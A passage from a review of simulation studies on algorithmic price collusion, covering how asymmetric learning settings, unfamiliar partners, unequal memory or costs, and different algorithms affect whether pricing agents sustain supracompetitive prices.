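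For sellers that see past or current prices, the authors also looked for punishment. They ran the forced-cut test on trained and untrained pairs and recorded each seller's next 30 updates. They measured how similar the reactions were, allowing for delays, and used a clustering program to group them without labels showing which sellers had been trained. A score of 1 means the groups matched the trained and untrained sellers exactly, and a score near 0 means they matched no better than chance.

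Comparing trained sellers with untrained ones gives the forced-cut test the baseline it needs. However, a high score shows only that training gave the sellers a recognizable reaction, and that reaction might not deter a well-planned deviation. The authors also trained only ten pairs for each value of q.

Sellers that priced at random on this grid would have a collusion index of about 0.4, because the grid runs from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. The index in the middle row of the table is barely above that level, so it is not a competitive result. Independent timing removed most signs of punishment among the sellers in that row, but buyers would still have paid well above the Nash price.

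Independent timing gives buyers little protection if sellers can see each other's current prices, as many online sellers can. Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independent timing. Conjeaud and colleagues point out that a tool that checks a rival's website and reprices whenever the rival does would raise q. A surge in demand that triggers both sellers' software would also raise q, as would a marketplace that processes all price changes together.

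Regulation can have the same effect. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues cite several studies that found higher prices and tacit collusion there. They contrast this with Germany, where a price-transparency rule without simultaneous updates increased competition. The comparison fits their simulations, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

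### Price experiments that coincide

Sellers can also mislead each other when they test prices. *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies sellers that treat themselves as monopolists and ignore their rivals' prices. Each seller uses an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which always picks the price with the highest score. A price's score is its average profit so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the seller has charged it. In the basic version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price.

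UCB chooses randomly only to break ties, so two sellers with similar histories tend to test similar prices at the same time. In the simulated market, each seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.9 × (its own price) + 0.6 × (its rival's price). If one seller raises its price by 0.10 alone, it loses 0.09 units. If both raise their prices by 0.10 in the same round, each loses only 0.03. Each seller ignores its rival's price, so it underestimates how many sales it would lose by raising its own price alone.

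Hansen, Misra and Pai ran the algorithms for two million rounds and varied the amount of random noise in each seller's profit. With a lot of noise, the sellers' histories diverged and prices ended at the competitive level of 0.40. With little noise, prices were statistically indistinguishable from the monopoly price of 0.80. The two sellers' prices ended within a cent of each other in 3 percent of runs in the noisiest markets and 69 percent in the least noisy.

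Random experiments prevented this. Prices were competitive at every noise level when both sellers chose a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise charged the price with the best average profit. Spontaneous coupling, however, occurs even when 10 percent of moves are random. The results probably differ because these sellers average all the profits a price has ever earned. Q-learners give more weight to recent profits, so their estimates keep changing, which the coupling cycle requires.

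Pairing two different algorithms did not prevent tacit coordination in a simulation by Hansen, Misra and Pai. They matched a UCB seller with one that instantly copied its price, and the pair reached the monopoly price at every noise level. Two UCB sellers would have competed in a noisy market, but copying made the sellers' price experiments always coincide, so the mixed pair was worse for buyers there. A mixed pair should do better for buyers if the second algorithm changes its price independently of the first.

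Random timing should also help, because a seller that changes its price while its rival's stays fixed sees how many customers it loses from its own change. This is still a prediction for UCB, since Conjeaud and colleagues tested timing only with Q-learners.

### Sellers with different settings

Many studies report results for a wide range of learning and exploration rates, but most give both sellers the same values. Calvano and colleagues did this in their 10,000 combinations. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) also maps pricing patterns across a grid of these rates, which appear to be the same for both sellers. Such grids show whether collusion depends on a particular setting, but not what happens when the two sellers use different settings.

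Few studies give the agents different settings. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, list four earlier studies of Q-learning in two-seller price competition and mark only one as allowing unequal agents. The agents in that study had the same settings and differed only because they had trained with other partners. Three simulation studies give the two sellers different settings during training: Carissimo and colleagues' own, Conjeaud's, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025).

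Conjeaud simulated two memoryless Q-learners, each with its own constant exploration rate, in a market with logit demand. He tried every pairing of 40 rates between 0 and 1, running each pairing 50 times for two million rounds. Two sellers that never explore earn more than the Nash profit on average, because some pairs happen to start at high prices and stay there. Two sellers that explore moderately also collude. But collusion disappears when one seller explores and the other never does.

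This happens because a seller that never explores cannot return to a price it has given up on. Eventually its rival charges the lowest price for so long that the seller estimates every higher price to be worse. It then charges the lowest price forever, and the rival learns to do the same. This is a rare case in which a mixed pair is more competitive than either uniform pair, so the difference between the sellers is what lowers prices.

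Smaller differences in exploration have weaker effects. In simulations of the investment game, Conjeaud found that pairs with very different exploration rates were less likely to couple. The seller that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and it gains while its rival is still cooperating. *Beyond Human Intervention* reports a similar result for exploration that fades over time. With one seller's schedule fixed, the other earned more in the long run if its exploration faded more slowly. The paper concludes that collusion depends heavily on the sellers having the same settings.

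If exploring more than a rival is profitable, sellers that choose their own exploration rates will not stay different for long. Conjeaud has each seller choose its rate before the market opens. Apart from the case in which neither explores, both sellers in his pricing simulations explore at the same rate in equilibrium, and that rate is higher than the one that would maximize their joint profit. He also proves that both sellers earn more than the Nash profit in every equilibrium, so competition over exploration rates weakens collusion without ending it.

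Carissimo and colleagues let each seller choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten possible values for each. This gives a million possible pairs of settings for two sellers. They simulated every pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. In the only equilibrium, both sellers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of about 0.28 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices at these settings were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level.

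This is more consistent with Conjeaud's theorem than it first appears, because he counts any profit above the Nash level as collusive. He also scores sellers only on long-run profit, while Carissimo and colleagues count everything a seller earns while it learns. When they scored sellers on their final strategies instead, the equilibrium moved to an exploration rate of 0.44 and a discount factor of 0.99.

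In all of the pairs that did best jointly, one seller learned fast, explored often and was patient, while the other learned slowly, explored little and was impatient. The slower learner earned more. Carissimo and colleagues take this as evidence that asymmetry can increase collusion.

However, profits can rise in such a pair without any coordination. In their market, prices run from 0 to 6, costs are zero and buyers purchase 6 minus the lower price. If both sellers charge the competitive price of 1, their joint profit is 5. It is also 5 on average if both choose prices at random. If one seller chooses at random and the other charges 2, its best reply, the second earns 5.14 on average and the first 1.29, for a total of 6.43. With a monopoly profit of 9, the collusion index is 0.36, and the mixing effect is +0.36 because both uniform pairs score zero. The random seller's pricing makes it profitable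 for its rival to charge more, much as in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example.

The best pairs in the study were less extreme because exploration was capped at 0.5, but every pair still included at least one very noisy seller. Some combined a highly random seller with one that had learned to exploit it. The study is therefore good evidence that unequal settings can raise joint profits, but weak evidence that they help sellers coordinate. It also doesn't isolate the effect of unequal learning rates, because the sellers in the best pairs differed in all three settings.

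Carissimo and colleagues also argue that steady high prices are a sign that the designers coordinated their settings, because neither would have chosen them to maximize its own profit. This gives regulators something to test, but it assumes that designers tune their software well. Two shops that kept the same vendor's default settings could fail the test without agreeing to anything.

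## Simulations in which trained agents meet unfamiliar partners

Two shops can buy the same pricing program and use the same settings but end up with different pricing rules if each copy trained against a different rival. Firms would probably train these programs in a simulator before using them against competitors they had not trained against, because learning is too slow to run at live prices. In most of the simulations described so far, researchers instead trained two sellers together and then measured the prices that same pair set.

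### High prices disappear with a new partner

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) trained Q-learners in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used. They ran 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, and the pairs took more than two million rounds on average to settle. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost. They then froze each seller's policy, which is its rule for what to charge in each situation, and matched the seller with one from a separate training run. The new partner had the same cost and settings, and differed only in the random numbers used in its training.

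The index fell to about zero within the first 1,000 rounds and stayed there however long the frozen policies played. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a slightly smaller drop, from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 across 2,000 new pairings. Both members of a new pair came from pairs that averaged 0.669, so the mixing effect is about −0.53. A weak member cannot explain the drop, because the sellers are equally patient and well informed, and were equally collusive with their old partners.

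Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which a program learns details of its training that do not hold elsewhere. With 20 possible prices, a policy has to specify a price for each of 400 situations. Many different policies can keep a pair at a high price, as long as the two sellers' policies fit together. For example, two pairs that had settled on the same high price responded quite differently to a forced price cut. Some pairs returned to their high price from any starting point, while others could also get stuck elsewhere. When the researchers combined one seller from each kind of pair, the new pair could settle into any of several outcomes, none of which was the high price both sellers had charged before.

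A shared price does not help new partners coordinate. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers whose old pairs had settled on the same price, the index still fell to 0.138. These sellers already had a common price, so they failed because they could not predict each other's responses.

### How collusion comes back

Eschenbaum and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to let each seller see only its own last price, which cuts the number of situations from 400 to 20. Sellers with higher costs still learned to charge high prices, and their index was almost the same with a new partner as with the old one. The researchers call this robust collusion and suggest that firms could achieve it by coordinating the design of their programs.

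The robustness is less impressive than it sounds, because a frozen policy that sees only its own last price will charge the same sequence of prices against any rival. For the same reason, it cannot punish a price cut. The high prices look more like a failure to discover undercutting than a scheme that could survive a determined competitor. Profits fell when the sellers went on learning, which fits this reading.

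The other remedy was to let sellers with full information keep learning after they met. Profits averaged above the Nash level in the first 1,000 rounds, and the index was fairly high once prices settled again. When the new partner had a different cost, each seller still regained between 65 and 88 percent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their rematch. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the index there fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered as the sellers relearned.

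This relearning does not teach sellers to collude in general, so a seller has to start again each time it meets an unfamiliar partner. Eschenbaum and Zahn found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, a two-author version of the same project, that relearning restored high prices only in the current environment, even after sellers had gone through several environments in turn.

### When firms prepare for strangers

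A firm that expects to face a stranger can choose its policy accordingly. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied whether firms that do so would still collude. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners, which gave them 1,000 policies, and scored each policy on what it earned with its training partner and on what it earned against the rival that exploits it best. They then picked out three categories:

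- Less colluding policies were in the bottom third with their partner and the middle third against the exploiter.
- Colluding policies were in the top third with their partner but the bottom third against the exploiter.
- Robustly colluding policies were in the top third on both.

Before the market opens, each firm either picks a category and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005 for further learning, or starts from a random table with a rate of 0.5. This gives it ten options. Luo and colleagues call this choice a meta-game, since it is a choice of how to play the pricing game. Carissimo and colleagues also let firms choose settings, but for training rather than for use afterward. For each pair of options, Luo and colleagues drew policies at random, never matching a policy with itself or its training partner, and ran them against each other for 10,000 rounds. They then looked for equilibria,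 in which neither firm would gain by picking a different option.

Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80 percent of full collusion. In one equilibrium, both firms choose a colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5 and reach about 70 percent by the end. In another, firms randomize between that policy and robustly colluding ones, and reach about 50 percent. Firms that choose rationally can therefore recover much of the collusion lost when pairs have not trained together.

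But the recovery takes time. Averaged over all 10,000 rounds, the firms in the 70 percent equilibrium earned about 0.28 each, which gives an index of only about 0.50.

Random tables provide a cleaner test of whether similarity itself matters, because neither seller is trained and any difference cannot come from one of them having learned to collude better. Two sellers with different random tables reached about 65 percent, while two with identical random tables exceeded 80 percent.

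### Unequal learning rates and starting values

Unlike the studies of training, the meta-game also includes a comparison in which only the learning rate differs. The table gives average profits per round over the 10,000 rounds. Each seller would earn 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly.

| Category of both policies | Both at 0.5 | Both at 0.005 | One at 0.5 and one at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
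| Less colluding | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 and 0.27 |
| Colluding | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 and 0.26 |
| Robustly colluding | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

In every row, the mixed pair's average profit is about halfway between those of the two uniform pairs. The mixing effect is therefore close to zero, although rounding could hide an effect of up to about 0.09 in either direction. Fast learners collude more because they adapt to each other sooner, and replacing one with a slow learner lowers prices only because it makes the average seller slower. Unequal learning rates can change how the profit is divided. Among robustly colluding policies, the slow learner earned 0.27 and the fast one 0.24.

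Luo and colleagues tested whether collusion depends on matching learning rates. They let firms choose among rates from 0.3 to 0.7 and found an equilibrium that mixed 0.3 and 0.5, with an index of about 40 percent. They conclude that collusion does not rely on firms coordinating their rates. The payoffs in the table support this over a much wider range of rates, but the test also shows that the amount of collusion depends on which rates firms can choose.

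Starting values matter more. Luo and colleagues rescaled each trained table without changing the policy it implied. The highest entry equals the value of earning the monopoly profit forever (about 6.75) in an optimistic table, and the Nash profit forever (about 4.46) in a fully pessimistic one. Against a competitive rival, an optimistic seller earns less than its table predicts, so it tries other prices, as Q-learners with very high starting values do. A pessimistic seller earns roughly what its table predicts, so it has little reason to change its price.

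The results above all come from optimistic tables. When firms could also choose tables halfway between the two extremes, they all chose robustly colluding policies with halfway tables in equilibrium. The index over the whole run was about 0.24, compared with about 0.36 in the mixed equilibrium where every table was optimistic. Pairing a seller that had an optimistic table with one that had a halfway table again produced roughly the average of the two uniform pairs. With robustly colluding policies and a learning rate of 0.5, the seller with the optimistic table earned 0.25 and the one with the halfway table earned 0.27, so a seller benefits from an optimistic table only if its rival has one too.

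Unequal costs appear to reduce collusion the most. When one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, the low-cost seller chose less collusive policies and undercut its rival, and Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists. They contrast this with the 75.9 percent that Calvano and colleagues found with a larger cost difference and matched settings. However, the two studies differ in several ways, since the earlier sellers had also trained together and had far longer to learn.

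The effect of unequal costs appears much smaller against the proper baseline. Collusion also declined when both sellers had a cost of 0.8, because lower costs make undercutting more tempting. The index based on average profits in the mixed equilibria is roughly 0.36 when both costs are 1, 0.20 when both are 0.8, and a little over 0.25 when they differ, which is close to the average of the two equal-cost markets. Most of the remaining gain went to the low-cost seller, which earned about 0.36, compared with 0.31 under competition. Its rival earned 0.19, compared with 0.17.

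Luo and colleagues also ran a short version with language models, using four prices and 50 rounds. With no history, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini charged the competitive price unless the market happened to start at a high one. It behaved differently after seeing a record of play against either a robustly colluding Q-learner or tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the rival's last move. Pairs of sellers with the same history earned 0.30 (Q-learner) and 0.29 (tit-for-tat), while pairs with different histories earned 0.31, for a mixing effect of about +0.13. This is weak evidence that different experience can help sellers collude, because it rests on 40 runs and the prompt warned against price wars. Still, it suggests that a model's experience with other partners can carry over to a new one, which did not happen with frozen Q-learners.

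### One seller learns while the other stands still

Relearning restores collusion when both sellers do it, but if only one does, it may learn to exploit the other. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud retrained one of two algorithms while leaving its rival unchanged. The retrained algorithm learned to exploit its rival only if the pair had been colluding, so Courthoud proposes retraining as a test for collusion.

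Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, built a seller for this purpose. Its victims were three kinds of Q-learner from earlier studies, each trained in self-play, meaning against another learner of its own kind. The attacker works in three steps:

1. It varies its own price and records how the victim responds to each pair of prices. It always heads for the nearest pair it has not yet seen.
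2. When it has seen every pair it can reach, it has a complete map of the victim's relevant responses. This took at most 1,753 rounds.
3. It uses the map to find the repeating sequence of prices with the highest average payoff, and charges those prices from then on.

An attacker rewarded with its own profit exploits the victim, while one rewarded with the average of both sellers' profits steers the victim toward collusion. The table compares the results with those of two sellers trained in self-play. Costs are zero and prices run from 0 to 1.

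| Market | Profits of two self-play sellers | Exploiting: victim and attacker | Steering: each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest seller gets all buyers, total sales fixed | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0 and 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Cheapest seller gets all buyers, total sales fall with price | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0 and 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Logit demand | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 and 0.363 | 0.255 |

The exploited pair earned more in total than the self-play pair in all three markets. The difference is most striking in the first market, where the self-play sellers competed away almost all their profits. Against the attacker, the same kind of seller kept its price high and sold nothing, while the attacker charged slightly less and served every buyer. Rocher and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that costs €1 to supply. Buyers pay €16 whether the attacker exploits its rival or steers it, and only the sellers'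 split of the money changes.

An attacker has a reason to leave its victim some profit, because a firm whose profits suddenly vanish will probably switch off or retrain its program. When Rocher and colleagues let the victim retrain after each attack in a simulation, profits fell overall as the two sides took turns, and both sellers in the first market were soon earning nothing. Steering avoids this cycle of attacks and retraining because the victim earns nearly as much as it could expect against a rival of its own kind, or more. The attacker can also keep the victim's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level while earning far more itself, although the victim might still notice the gap between their profits.

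The attack works only if the victim follows a fixed rule, both sellers can see each other's prices, and the attacker accepts irregular profits while it explores. To steer the victim, the attacker must also estimate the victim's profit, so it assumes that both sellers face the same costs and demand. These conditions are easiest to meet when a firm trains its program offline and then stops updating it. Freezing a program's pricing rule therefore protects buyers from collusion between unfamiliar programs, but it also makes the rule easier for an attacker to learn.

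### How long unfamiliarity protects buyers

These results mean little for a real market until rounds are converted into time. Luo and colleagues assume one price change every 15 minutes, based on Amazon's repricing tool. They also note that collusion returned after roughly 40,000 rounds in earlier rematch studies.

| Event | Rounds | Time at one change every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finishes mapping a fixed rival | about 1,750 | 18 days |
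| Rationally chosen strangers reach 50 to 70 percent | 10,000 | 3 months |
| Collusion returns in earlier rematch studies | about 40,000 | 14 months |
| Two new Q-learners settle from scratch | 2 million | 57 years |

These times could be much shorter. Rocher and colleagues cite evidence that some Amazon sellers' algorithms change prices hundreds or thousands of times a day. At 1,000 changes a day, 40,000 rounds take 40 days. The estimates apply only to Q-learning, and the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found little evidence that sellers use it widely.

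A marketplace that matches agents could prolong the protection by changing their rivals often. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) compared agents that kept the same rival with agents that changed rivals. Keeping the same rival raised prices through the end of training when agents could not see the rival's price, but when they could see it, there was no clear effect by the end of training. Agents cannot punish a price cut they cannot see, at least without messages, so something other than the threat of punishment must have caused the increase. Changing rivals is impossible where location determines who competes, as with petrol stations.

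While agents are unfamiliar with each other, the losses fall mostly on sellers. Over the first 100 rounds, most of the unfamiliar agents that Luo and colleagues paired without further learning earned less than they would have under competition. One seller can lose a lot even when the average profit is near the competitive level. If one seller charges 1.44 and the other is still at 1.92, the first earns 0.35 and the second 0.11, against 0.22 each at the Nash price. The collusion index is about 0.06, and buyers pay 1.50 on average, only slightly more than the Nash price of 1.47, so almost the entire cost of the mismatch falls on the seller that kept its price high.

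That seller has a strong incentive to end the mismatch, and the quickest way is to use a program trained with its competitor's. A vendor could train two copies of its program together and sell them to competing shops, which would give both shops a familiar partner from the first day. Luo and colleagues suggest detecting this by looking at how often the programs revise their policies before they reach high prices. Programs trained separately need many revisions, while jointly trained pairs need few or none.

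## Simulations with unequal memory, costs or algorithms

Two pricing programs that train together can still differ in how much they remember, what their goods cost to supply, or how they learn. Further training can help a program adjust to an unfamiliar partner, but it does not remove these differences.

### Unequal memory

*Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (Siegieda, 2026) simulates two Q-learners that sell the same product, have no costs and take turns setting a price, with one seller's price fixed while the other moves. They choose from seven evenly spaced prices between 0 and 1, inclusive. Total demand is 1 minus the lower price. The cheaper seller gets all of it, or each gets half if the prices are equal. The monopoly price is 1/2.

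A seller with one-period memory sees only its rival's last price, so it distinguishes 7 situations. A seller with two-period memory also sees its own last price, so it distinguishes 49. A memoryless seller sees no past prices and learns a single price for all circumstances. Siegieda ran each combination 1,000 times, for 500,000 rounds each, then used a clustering program to group the runs by the prices charged in the last 50,000 rounds. The two averages at the bottom of the table combine the figures for each group.

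| Where prices settled | Both one-period | One-period and two-period | One-period and memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0% | 0% | 74.2% |
| 1/3 | 42.0% | 40.6% | 16.4% |
| 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 51.2% | 8.4% |
| 2/3 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Repeating price cycle | 29.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Average posted price | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Average of the lower price | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilizes collusion. It does stabilize prices, which stayed fixed in 70.5 percent of runs when the sellers had equal memory, 95 percent when one had a longer memory, and all runs when one had no memory. But stable prices can also be low. Siegieda says prices are higher with a memoryless rival than with equal memory, but the results show the opposite, averaging 0.23 with a memoryless rival and 0.42 with equal memory.

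The price of 1/6 is a one-shot Nash price, so it is not supracompetitive by the usual definition. A seller that raised its price would lose every buyer, and the only lower price is zero, which would earn it nothing. Siegieda counts 1/6 as slightly collusive because each seller earns 0.069 there, above the study's benchmark of 0.061, the average profit in a competitive price cycle.

A memoryless seller ends up there because it can respond to a price cut only by slowly relearning, so its rival profits from undercutting it. If it charges 1/2, the rival earns 0.125 per round by matching that price and 0.222 by charging 1/3. If it charges 1/3, the rival earns 0.111 by matching and 0.139 by charging 1/6. Cutting below 1/6 gains the rival nothing. The quarter of runs that stayed above 1/6 therefore look like spurious collusion, in which the seller with memory never learned that undercutting was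 more profitable.

Giving one seller a longer memory had the opposite effect. When one seller had two-period memory, monopoly pricing became twice as common, and most of the price cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back up, disappeared. The average posted price understates this change because buyers go to the cheaper seller. In the equal-memory cycles, posted prices averaged about 0.46, which Siegieda describes as close to the monopoly level, but the cheaper seller's price averaged only 0.30. One possible reason for the change is that a seller that remembers its own last price can tell whether its rival matched or undercut it, though Siegieda did not test this. The seller with the longer memory had a clear advantage only in the 5 percent of runs that still cycled, where it earned 0.132 and its rival 0.059.

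The study doesn't measure a mixing effect directly, because it includes no pair of memoryless sellers and no pair with two-period memory. For the memoryless seller, we can still work out the sign. If two memoryless sellers would charge 1/6, the two uniform pairs would average about 0.30, which is 0.07 above the mixed pair. A higher price would widen the gap. Mixing therefore almost certainly lowers the price, but the memoryless seller's weakness at coordinating is enough to explain this, because Calvano and colleagues found that memoryless sellers price close to the competitive level anyway.

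For the longer memory, it is unknown whether mixing makes monopoly pricing more or less common. The effect would be zero if two sellers with two-period memory reached the monopoly price in 77 percent of runs. If they reached it less often, unequal memory itself would make monopoly pricing more common.

The short list of available prices may also affect the results. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, built the market that Siegieda reused and found that Q-learners end up in price cycles more often when they have more prices to choose from. Fixed prices, and any stabilizing effect of memory on them, may be less common in a market where sellers can undercut each other by a cent.

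### Unequal costs

Economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion, because the sellers disagree about the best price and have no obvious way to split the profit. In the extreme case where the products are identical, joint profit is highest when the high-cost seller shuts down, which it has no reason to do unless the other seller pays it.

Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, studied unequal costs with two Q-learners that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The market price is 91 minus total output. Both learners start with a unit cost of 19, and the researchers widen the gap in six steps until one has a cost of 1 and the other 37. These costs keep total competitive output at 48 throughout. Both learners have the same settings and remember one round. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

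| | Costs of 19 and 19 | Costs of 1 and 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit under competition | 1,152 | 1,800 |
| Total profit in the simulations | about 1,275 | about 1,800 |
| Highest possible joint profit | 1,296 | 2,025 |
| Collusion index | 0.85 | about 0 |
| Competitive price | 43 | 43 |
| Price that maximizes joint profit | 55 | 46 |
| Price in the simulations | about 51 | above 46 |

Collusion, as measured by profit, disappears at the widest cost gap. Martin and colleagues did not simulate pairs in which both sellers had a cost of 1 or both had a cost of 37, but with this demand curve either pair would face a scaled copy of the equal-cost market. An index of about 0.85 is therefore a reasonable guess for both, which would put the mixing effect near −0.85.

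The overcharge to buyers shrinks by far less than the index suggests. With equal costs, buyers pay about 8 more than the competitive price. At the widest cost gap, they still pay at least 3 more, and the price is higher than the low-cost seller would charge as a monopolist. The missing profit is lost to higher production costs, because the high-cost seller keeps producing and each unit it makes costs 36 more than it would have cost its rival.

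The split of the profit follows a fairly simple rule, which bargaining theorists call equal relative gains. Each seller has a fallback, the most it could earn if its rival produced the maximum output of 45. The rule gives both sellers the same multiple of their fallbacks and makes that multiple as large as possible. At the widest cost gap, the fallbacks are about 506 and 20, so the low-cost seller should earn 25 times as much as the other. The best available split in that ratio is roughly 1,750 and 70. Under competition, the two would earn 1,764 and 36.

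By this rule, the low-cost seller gains nothing from restraint, while the high-cost seller nearly doubles its profit. Martin and colleagues describe both sellers' profits as well above the competitive level at every gap, which is hard to reconcile with their own total of about 1,800. Overall, the rule fits the simulations well, with an average squared error for total profit of 654, compared with 7,945 for the competitive prediction and 41,506 for joint profit maximization.

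The high prices depended on memory. Without it, output and profits stayed close to the Nash level at every cost gap. The researchers also tested the most tempting one-round deviation, and in more than 60 percent of runs neither seller could gain from it. This is some evidence that the sellers punished deviations, though the test covered only deviations lasting one round.

These cost differences are much larger than the one Luo and colleagues gave their separately trained sellers. In that study, the mixed pair's result was close to the average of the equal-cost pairs. A modest cost difference may therefore have little effect on collusion, while a very large one removes most of the sellers' gain but only part of the buyers' loss.

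### Different algorithms

Sellers that buy from different vendors may run methods with little in common. Bichler and colleagues paired four bandit algorithms, which learn only from their own profits and never see a rival's price:

- UCB-Tuned is a version of the upper confidence bound method that also considers how much each price's profit has varied.
- Epsilon-greedy usually charges the price with the best average profit and occasionally picks one at random.
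- Thompson sampling draws a guess at each price's profit from its current beliefs and charges the price with the highest guess.
- Exp3 charges each price with a probability that grows with its estimated past earnings.

Every pair of algorithms played in five two-seller markets, with ten runs of 250,000 rounds in each. Two UCB-Tuned sellers reached high prices on average, although the runs varied widely. All other pairs ended near the Nash price, though the pair of UCB-Tuned and epsilon-greedy was slightly above it. The mixing effect for UCB-Tuned is therefore roughly minus half the index of the UCB-Tuned pair, because the mixed pairs and the other uniform pairs all scored about zero. But the mixed pairs were no more competitive than two copies of the partner algorithm, so replacing both UCB-Tuned sellers would have lowered prices just as much.

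UCB-Tuned pairs probably price high because their price experiments coincide, as in the simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai, and a partner that picks some prices at random keeps the experiments from coinciding.

Bichler and colleagues say prices are high only when sellers share an algorithm, but their appendix contains two exceptions. In the first, a seller using UCB-Tuned and one using the simpler UCB1 still priced noticeably above the Nash level, although the two algorithms calculate their exploration bonuses differently. Two vendors that adapt the same textbook method may therefore not differ enough to prevent high prices. The second exception occurs in larger groups, where replacing one UCB-Tuned seller lowered prices, but the remaining UCB sellers still kept them above the Nash level. With ten sellers, prices were supracompetitive whenever most used UCB-Tuned and the rest used Exp3.

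A proof also covers sellers with different algorithms, as long as all the algorithms are mean-based, meaning that they almost never pick an action whose average past reward is clearly worse than another's. In the symmetric versions of the standard pricing games, these sellers eventually charge the Nash price or one close to it, even if they enter the market at different times. The proof does not establish how quickly this happens. In two simulations, one with Exp3 and the other with Thompson sampling, one seller had the market to itself for the first 50,000 rounds. Prices fell once a second seller entered, but they still had not reached the competitive level after another 200,000 rounds. The proof does not cover the versions of Exp3 and Thompson sampling used in these simulations.

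An algorithm that competes in a simple market may not compete in a complicated one. Bichler and colleagues tested Thompson sampling in a simulated breakfast-cereal market with 24 products, and about half of the five runs ended with high prices. They suspect that slow learning kept prices high. Whatever the cause, the uniform groups in such a market no longer provide a competitive baseline.

Q-learning does badly against other methods. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, found that a simple alternative earns more. In the published version, they add that Q-learners collude only if both firms commit to the same algorithm, settings, list of prices and starting moment, which they think would need an explicit cartel agreement.

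Part of their criticism is that an algorithm should be scored by the discounted profit a firm earns from the first round, while most studies count profit only after learning has finished. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after round 100 contributes only 0.6 percent of the total, and Q-learners need at least 400,000 rounds to settle, so the collusive profits barely count. However, no shop that reprices every 15 minutes would discount its profits by 5 percent each time, so the mismatch is partly due to the standard simulation's discount factor. Their claim about identical settings is also too strong, since Luo and colleagues' sellers still colluded in an equilibrium that mixed two learning rates.

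Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, compared Q-learning with an actor-critic algorithm in a market where sellers choose quantities. In the actor-critic algorithm, one neural network chooses actions and a second estimates how good they are. Q-learners cooperated with each other, though less when they explored more thoroughly, and the seeming collusion disappeared when sellers used the actor-critic method. When a Q-learner competed with an actor-critic seller, the latter consistently did better. Results were similar with two other methods, Exp3 and Reinforce.

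A firm whose rival uses Q-learning would therefore earn more by switching to a better algorithm. Abada and colleagues modeled this choice as a game in which managers pick an algorithm before the market opens, and found that it can end in competition. They do not claim that it always will, because collusion between simple algorithms may still be one of the equilibria. More advanced learning does not guarantee competition either, and den Boer and colleagues cite work by Hettich as an example of collusive behavior with more advanced reinforcement learning.

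### Why some mixed pairs still collude

Bhole and Surana (2025), in *Tacit collusion by pricing algorithms*, simulated a tournament among seven algorithms and found that supracompetitive prices survived when firms chose different ones, whereas the evidence above suggests that different algorithms compete. The algorithms also needed less than a thousandth of the time reported in other recent studies. Where Q-learners take 400,000 rounds, these algorithms would take under 400, or about four days at one price change every 15 minutes.

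The best performers were nice, forgiving, provocable and flexible. The first three terms are used in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A nice strategy is never the first to defect, which here means undercutting. A provocable one responds when its rival defects, and a forgiving one goes back to cooperating afterward.

These traits help explain the disagreement. Bandit sellers cannot see their rivals' prices, so they can coordinate only if their mistakes coincide, which usually requires two similar algorithms. A seller that responds promptly to price cuts can coordinate with a different algorithm, as long as that algorithm can learn that price cuts are unprofitable.

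In Siegieda's market, suppose one seller copies its rival's last price and both charge 1/2. The rival may be any kind of learner. If it cuts its price to 1/3, it earns 0.222 instead of 0.125 for one round, a gain of 0.097. The copier then matches the cut, and the rival earns 0.111 in each later round, 0.014 less than before, so the gain is gone after seven of them. The rival also loses profit if it goes back to 1/2, because it sells nothing until the copier raises its price too. A learner that tracks profits over more than a few rounds can discover this without knowing how the copier works. Against a memoryless seller, the same cut would have kept raising the rival's profit until that seller relearned its price.

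| Pair of different sellers | Who responds to a rival's price | Resulting prices |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-Tuned with Exp3 or Thompson sampling | Neither | Near the Nash price |
| UCB-Tuned with UCB1 | Neither, but their methods are similar | Noticeably above the Nash price |
| UCB with a seller that copies its price | The copier | Monopoly price |
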